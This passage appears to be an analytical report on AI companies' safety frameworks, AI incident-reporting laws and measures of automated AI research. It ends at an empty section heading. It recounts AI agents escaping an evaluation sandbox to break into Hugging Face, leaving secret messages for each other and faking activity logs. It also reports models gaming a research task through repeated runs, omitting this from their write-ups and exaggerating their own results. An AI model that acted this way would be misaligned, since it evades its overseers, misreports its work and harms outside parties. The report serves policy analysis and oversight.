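The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is much wider for automated AI research. The company recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own staff could not do so either, and that the models themselves are unlikely to. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, record all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically and publish the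 results. It could do all of this without showing, as its recommendation requires, that the danger is contained.

Two promises to delay development remain. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is a few months behind, which is when a company would find it hardest to stop.

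Anthropic mainly argues that the public cares about the total risk from AI rather than the risk from one company. It says that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It adds that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid.

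Some critics objected that Anthropic's staff had encouraged outsiders to treat the old policy as a firm commitment and hold the company to it. Anthropic has since faced wider criticism from people who work on AI safety. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

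The argument about rivals is a good reason for an exception to a pause, but a policy can include an exception and still keep the rule. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop if it failed to put the safeguards in place, and it would have had to justify carrying on. Now it must explain publicly why the benefits of its models outweigh their risks, but it is obliged to stop only if one of the two narrow promises applies. However, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance, and an honest statement of its limits may be more useful to a government deciding whether to legislate.

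Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with public goals, and it reports whether it has met them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. It reported success in October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. Such goals can speed up useful work, but they restrain a company less than a promise to stop, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

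### November 2026: a threshold met and a voluntary delay

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). According to a document about its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold but was uncertain.

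In famine terms, Anthropic's filing was a projection rather than a finding about current conditions. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because much of the evidence lags behind the research that produced it. But the Famine Review Committee published the assumptions behind its Somalia projection, whereas Anthropic did not specify in its filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

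Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead probably did not apply, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security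 work, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors do not always punish restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay is real restraint, and no trigger required it. Outsiders cannot tell what would end the delay, because Anthropic did not publish a measure of security or alignment that the model must reach before training begins. The company will therefore decide in January whether its own progress is good enough.

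Pausing releases also doesn't stop a company from using its models internally. An unreleased model can still speed up research, sabotage the work it is given, or be stolen.

Frameworks that developers wrote mainly with public release in mind cover the dangers of internal use unevenly. Google requires deployment safeguards for high-risk internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds, but for weapons and cyberattacks it requires them only before external release. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This is a duty to report the risk, and the 30 days begin only when the company makes that determination. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

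### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed independent grading of AI companies' safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

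The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
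| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance, even though this is where companies could most easily copy other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve policies on METR's list mention accountability, but METR counted any mention, while Stelling and colleagues looked for specific arrangements.

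The percentages come from a benchmark that SaferAI itself proposed, and its choice of weights affects every total. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a careless developer with a thorough document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document. They predate Anthropic's February revision, so its 34 per cent applies to the earlier version of its policy. The low scores on particular criteria are more informative than the ranking. For example, no company scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

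That last weakness makes the thresholds hard to enforce. Companies define them with words such as "severe", "acceptable" and "significantly", and often describe the extra help a model gives an attacker as "meaningful uplift". If novices complete three of ten steps towards a weapon without a model and six with it, a critic could say the model doubled their ability. The developer could reply that they still failed at four steps and had no weapon. Without a number agreed in advance, either interpretation is defensible. Karnofsky's tripwire at least specifies the novice's budget, time and chance of success.

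The famine scale shows that precise thresholds make claims easier to check. Israel could dispute the malnutrition threshold in Gaza in detail because the IPC had published a figure and a way of deriving it. Nobody can do the same kind of check on a claim that a model does not "significantly help".

Even a precise threshold may measure the wrong thing, as the one in Malawi's drought insurance did. Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. It published both changes with its reasons, so outsiders can judge whether it was correcting a mistake or making the threshold harder to reach. Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had weakened companies' commitments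 without a clear justification. Loose wording matters more now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, because a court would first have to work out what the company had promised.

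## Legal triggers for AI incidents

Some laws now set triggers that AI companies cannot revise on their own. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. The EU AI Act has a similar reporting duty. SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

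### What California requires

SB 53 covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of these models must report:

- *Weight theft:* someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
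- *Catastrophe:* a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- *Loss of control:* the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception:* a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

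The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A loss of control is reportable if it causes even one death, so the figure of 50 is not a general threshold for reporting.

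SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in its whistleblower section, where theft of model weights counts even if it only damages property. This definition determines which employees the whistleblower protections cover, though some accounts misquote it as the reporting rule. If thieves used stolen weights to commit $10 million of fraud, the theft would meet the whistleblower definition, but the developer would not have to report it.

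California legislators chose this narrow scope when they weakened a duty to report hacking so that it applied only if physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's bill at the time required reports even of potential serious harm. But New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now define reportable incidents exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

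A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

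The office must review each report and may forward it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the developer, stop a test or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

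The only action these thresholds trigger is therefore the report itself. This fits the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. But a law meant to produce evidence needs a low threshold. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies only have to report deaths and massive damage, the state will learn little that it would not have heard anyway.

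### What the EU requires

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 of the Act lists four kinds of outcome that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
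- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Developers can sign its code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The Commission's powers go well beyond California's. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from 2 August 2026. An incident report does not automatically trigger any of these measures, so the Commission still has to decide whether to act.

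The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation.

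### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated environment. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to California's later complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They gained access to five customer datasets.

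Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. A spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The incident caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only SB 53's deception category could have applied. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

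Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the incident met the rest of the definition. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It looked even harder to prove that the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the break-in caused little monetary loss and no injuries.

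Evidence that emerged in August strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. METR's investigation found that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the local news site Mission Local. The question of catastrophic risk remains open. When agents escape a test and attack an outside company on their own initiative, that seems to be some evidence of greater danger, but the law's threshold is a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

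At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His reading of the rule was defensible, but the rule is badly designed. To know whether it must report an incident, a developer must determine what the agents intended and how much the incident changed the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to help answer such questions. And if a developer decides it doesn't have to report, the state has no report it can use to check that decision.

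The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better. But at least one of the models was unreleased, and the AI Act's duties mainly cover models on the EU market, so it is unclear whether the five-day deadline applied.

OpenAI's voluntary announcement came sooner than SB 53's deadline would have required. A broader rule might have helped earlier, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If the law had made that activity reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, weeks before the attack. It is unknown whether the early signs were serious enough to alarm anyone outside the company.

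### What followed without a trigger

Officials responded mostly through general powers unrelated to any incident report. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced a joint demand from 15 states (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement.

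The suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

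According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public had learned of at most a third of them through voluntary reporting.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The orders therefore probably matter more than the penalties. They could restrain OpenAI in a way that SB 53's reporting rule cannot, but only after litigation, and several generations of models may be released before it ends.

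The independent investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that the company limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The published account is therefore much more informative about what the agents did than about whether the company should have stopped them.

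The incident has changed the politics of regulation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). California also enacted two laws that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI.

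Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, told Mission Local in September that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was then running for Congress, partly on AI safety, and had an interest in saying so. But SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which could have exposed weak safeguards whether or not any single incident was reportable.

Newsom's office responded to such criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but the definitions it must review are those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers, not which incidents those companies must report.

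### Testing escalation rules on ten incidents

The gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed is one of several that Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found in existing rules. They designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten documented incidents. The procedure has eight criteria:

1. AI must have been a cause of the incident.
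2. Existing rules must not exclude the incident, as they often do for military uses.
3. Help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control calls for immediate escalation, before anyone confirms harm.
4. Assessors group the incident with earlier ones that share a root cause.
5. They identify the type of harm and rate its severity from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as severe.
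6. They ask whether containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. They ask whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. They check whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other developers or countries share.

The three possible outcomes are escalation, when countries need to coordinate a response; an alert, which means sharing information or offering support; and discarding the incident, when it needs no international response.

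| Incident | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with AI help | Cyberattack | Escalate |
| Mass production of non-consensual deepfakes | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from talking to chatbots | Psychological harm | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Poisoning of the data that models learn from | Manipulation | Escalate |
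| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Multiple agents | Alert |
| Misaligned behaviour by an autonomous agent | Loss of control | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Chemical or biological weapon | Discard |
| Military targeting with AI | Military | Discard |
| Failure to pass on a credible warning | Public safety | Discard |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage case. It was less reliable for harm that builds up. Gomez and colleagues say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated on severity once assessors grouped the separate cases. But they also say that neither scored above 3 in any category of harm, and that the procedure has no way to add categories together. Both escalations therefore seem to rest on the researchers' judgement rather than the written rule.

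The researchers tested their own procedure on incidents they chose themselves. They did not test SB 53 or the EU AI Act, and their criticisms of those laws come mainly from comparing the legal texts with what the ten cases required. They give four reasons why such rules miss incidents.

*Waiting for confirmed harm.* A developer may see someone steal its weights but never learn what the thief does with them. If the duty to report depends on deaths or injuries, the warning may come too late or not at all. The death-rate requirement for declaring famine caused the same delay in Somalia in 2022. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want similar automatic triggers where the time to act is short, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no single party can observe both the danger and its consequences. SB 53's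 deception category is the only one they found in either law that applies fully without confirmed harm. The Hugging Face case shows that removing the harm requirement is not enough if the remaining conditions are too hard to judge.

Legal triggers that assess incidents one at a time can miss the severity of a larger pattern. At its peak, the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised or intimate images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but researchers rated the whole pattern 4 or 5. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "single incident" and has no rule for combining related cases. EU financial rules already require firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

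Some legal definitions of an AI incident are hard to test. An engineer cannot readily tell from a model's logs whether the model has infringed EU obligations on fundamental rights. Someone would first have to list those obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in the data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to test but miss moderate harm. The same EU financial rules offer a middle course, with several measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

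Legal triggers that treat harm as an event do not suit continuing harm, which has no start date from which to count 15 days. For example, OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that applied whenever such harm was present would always apply. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal level of harm and escalating when its rate, severity or spread changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud.

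Tracking changes in harm would catch a sudden deterioration, but it could also make a high level of harm seem normal. In Somalia, donors had become so used to emergency levels of malnutrition that they struggled to recognise a disastrous year. A rule for AI would need to trigger when harm passes an absolute limit as well as when it rises suddenly.

Whether better definitions help also depends on who holds the evidence. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. No reporting duty on developers, however well drafted, could have caught those campaigns.

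### Whether governments could act on a report

A report helps only if the government that receives it can act on it. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, so no government had to. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a pilot study published in August, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues examine what governments would need in a more serious crisis. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect the model, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would allow that agency to order a shutdown.

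The researchers assembled varied scenarios in four areas: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario, they asked whether a given government capability, such as containing a deployed system, would apply, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how effective it would be and how much harm it might do to others.

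They judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could use the capability in time only if it had prepared beforehand. The outlook was better for biological and cyber crises, where existing institutions could handle part of the response, than for loss of control and concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in any of the 12 could undermine the whole response. Aid agencies in Somalia had a similar problem in 2011, when money was of limited use without access, staff and legal protection.

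These results are very preliminary. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. When several scenarios fitted the same slot, they chose the most severe one, which probably made governments look less prepared. They also did not audit any government. The study is better evidence that officials should check their powers and staffing in advance than it is of how badly any country would perform.

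The pilot also suggests that governments could start by preparing to mobilise their institutions and act jointly with other countries, since both measures ranked near the top under almost every strategy the researchers considered. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could build those capabilities before agreeing on how likely each crisis is. But the researchers judged that mobilising institutions would decide the outcome in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems would do so in 32 per cent, the highest share of any measure. A government that prepared only to coordinate could therefore convene the right people quickly after a warning and still be unable to stop the system.

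## Automated AI research and proposals to pace it

A duty to report incidents takes effect only after something has gone wrong. *Automated AI research*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could give an earlier warning. It matters more than any single dangerous ability because it could speed up progress in all of them at once, including biology, hacking and persuasion, and leave governments less time to respond to each change. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, automation could compress many years of progress into months in some economic models.

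Automated AI research comes before other AI dangers much as failed rains come before poor harvests, high prices and malnutrition. Anyone with satellite data can measure rainfall, but AI companies hold most of the data on how far they have automated their own work.

### What the measures count

The table lists the six kinds of measure available in late 2026. A leading measure changes before AI abilities in general start to improve faster, and a lagging measure changes afterwards. Epoch AI, an independent research group, compiles the index in the last row.

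| Measure | What it counts | Who holds the data | How often it appears | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Share of a company's new code | The company | When the company chooses | Leads, but is near its ceiling |
| Use of AI agents | Hours that agents run, or the price of running them | The company | When the company chooses | Leads |
| Tasks completed unaided | Share of researchers' requests that agents finish without help | The company | When the company chooses | Leads |
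| Length of task | How long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time | METR | When METR tests new models | Leads |
| Choice of next step | How often a model matches a researcher's judgement about what to do next | The company | When the company chooses | Leads |
| Overall capability | Combined score on many tests | Epoch AI, though companies keep their own versions | As new models come out | Lags |

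### Steep growth inside the companies

Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae reported in October that the share had passed 90 per cent in September. Because the share cannot rise much further, it can give little further warning, even if the models become much more capable.

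OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, reported that the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 in October, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

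These figures measure effort rather than results. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the runtime figure does not mean OpenAI's research goes three times faster.

Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from OpenAI's November report. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks writing the software that serves models to users.

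Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could rise because they have learned what agents do well, or fall because they have started to delegate harder work. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

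Estimates of how fast the horizon grows differ widely. The table shows what each would mean for a model that starts at one hour.

| Source | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 hours |
| The Next Web's account of the recent trend | About 4 months | 8 hours |
| An online analysis of METR's 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 hours |

The analysis in the last row, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. One likely reason is that to establish a time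 horizon, testers need to know how long skilled people take on each task, which is expensive to find out once the tasks last for days.

Coding skill alone would not automate research, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by having it choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

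### Epoch AI's less dramatic findings

Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score, which makes it the most direct public check on whether this activity is producing better models faster. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

In October, Epoch AI published an experiment on whether models could do a whole research project themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips and instructed them to invent a training method. It compared their results with those of a method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method, and neither had internet access.

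Sol's best method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper also failed to match its result, so they seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

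Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

### How both can be true

A large speed-up in one part of research may have only a modest effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend four writing code and six running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, about 1.6 times faster overall. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may also become a tighter limit. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced in August.

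Speeding up researchers is also easier than replacing them. Epoch AI's experiment required a model to do everything from the first idea to the final result, while most tasks at OpenAI come from a researcher who already knows what to ask for. In the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A model can therefore save a researcher days of work and still fail Epoch AI's test. The experiment also involved only one invention, which is a small sample.

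The index and the company figures also cover different models and periods. Epoch AI has to wait until it can test a model before scoring it, whereas a company can test its own models months before release. An industry-wide index may also show little change when only one company has accelerated.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement error. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at their tasks. In Epoch AI's experiment, models exaggerated their own results. They might not be too generous when grading others' work, but people should check a sample of their grades before anyone attaches a trigger to these figures.

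### Just under a factor of two

METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure the overall effect at one company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

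Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

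METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

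Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, since publishing the evidence could worsen the acceleration it documents, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

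A twofold speedup meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the actual speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97.

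In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic then said in its 10 November filing that it had.

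An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is not meaningfully different from 2. Michelson and colleagues found that famine analysts tended to place areas just below the line for Phase 3, and Anthropic's public wording in August had the same effect. One case is not enough to show a pattern. Anthropic did say privately that it might be over the line, but the public saw only the part of the assessment that required no action.

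The doubling is also too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR could only estimate that the trend being extrapolated is now moving at between about 1.3 and 3 times its old rate.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026).

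The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter had support from people who direct the research it describes. But the signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed. The percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

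The letter asks for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Anthropic had made a similar case in June, saying it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to The Decoder. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI said survival required coordinating to slow down (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September, Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

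### The Institute for Progress proposal

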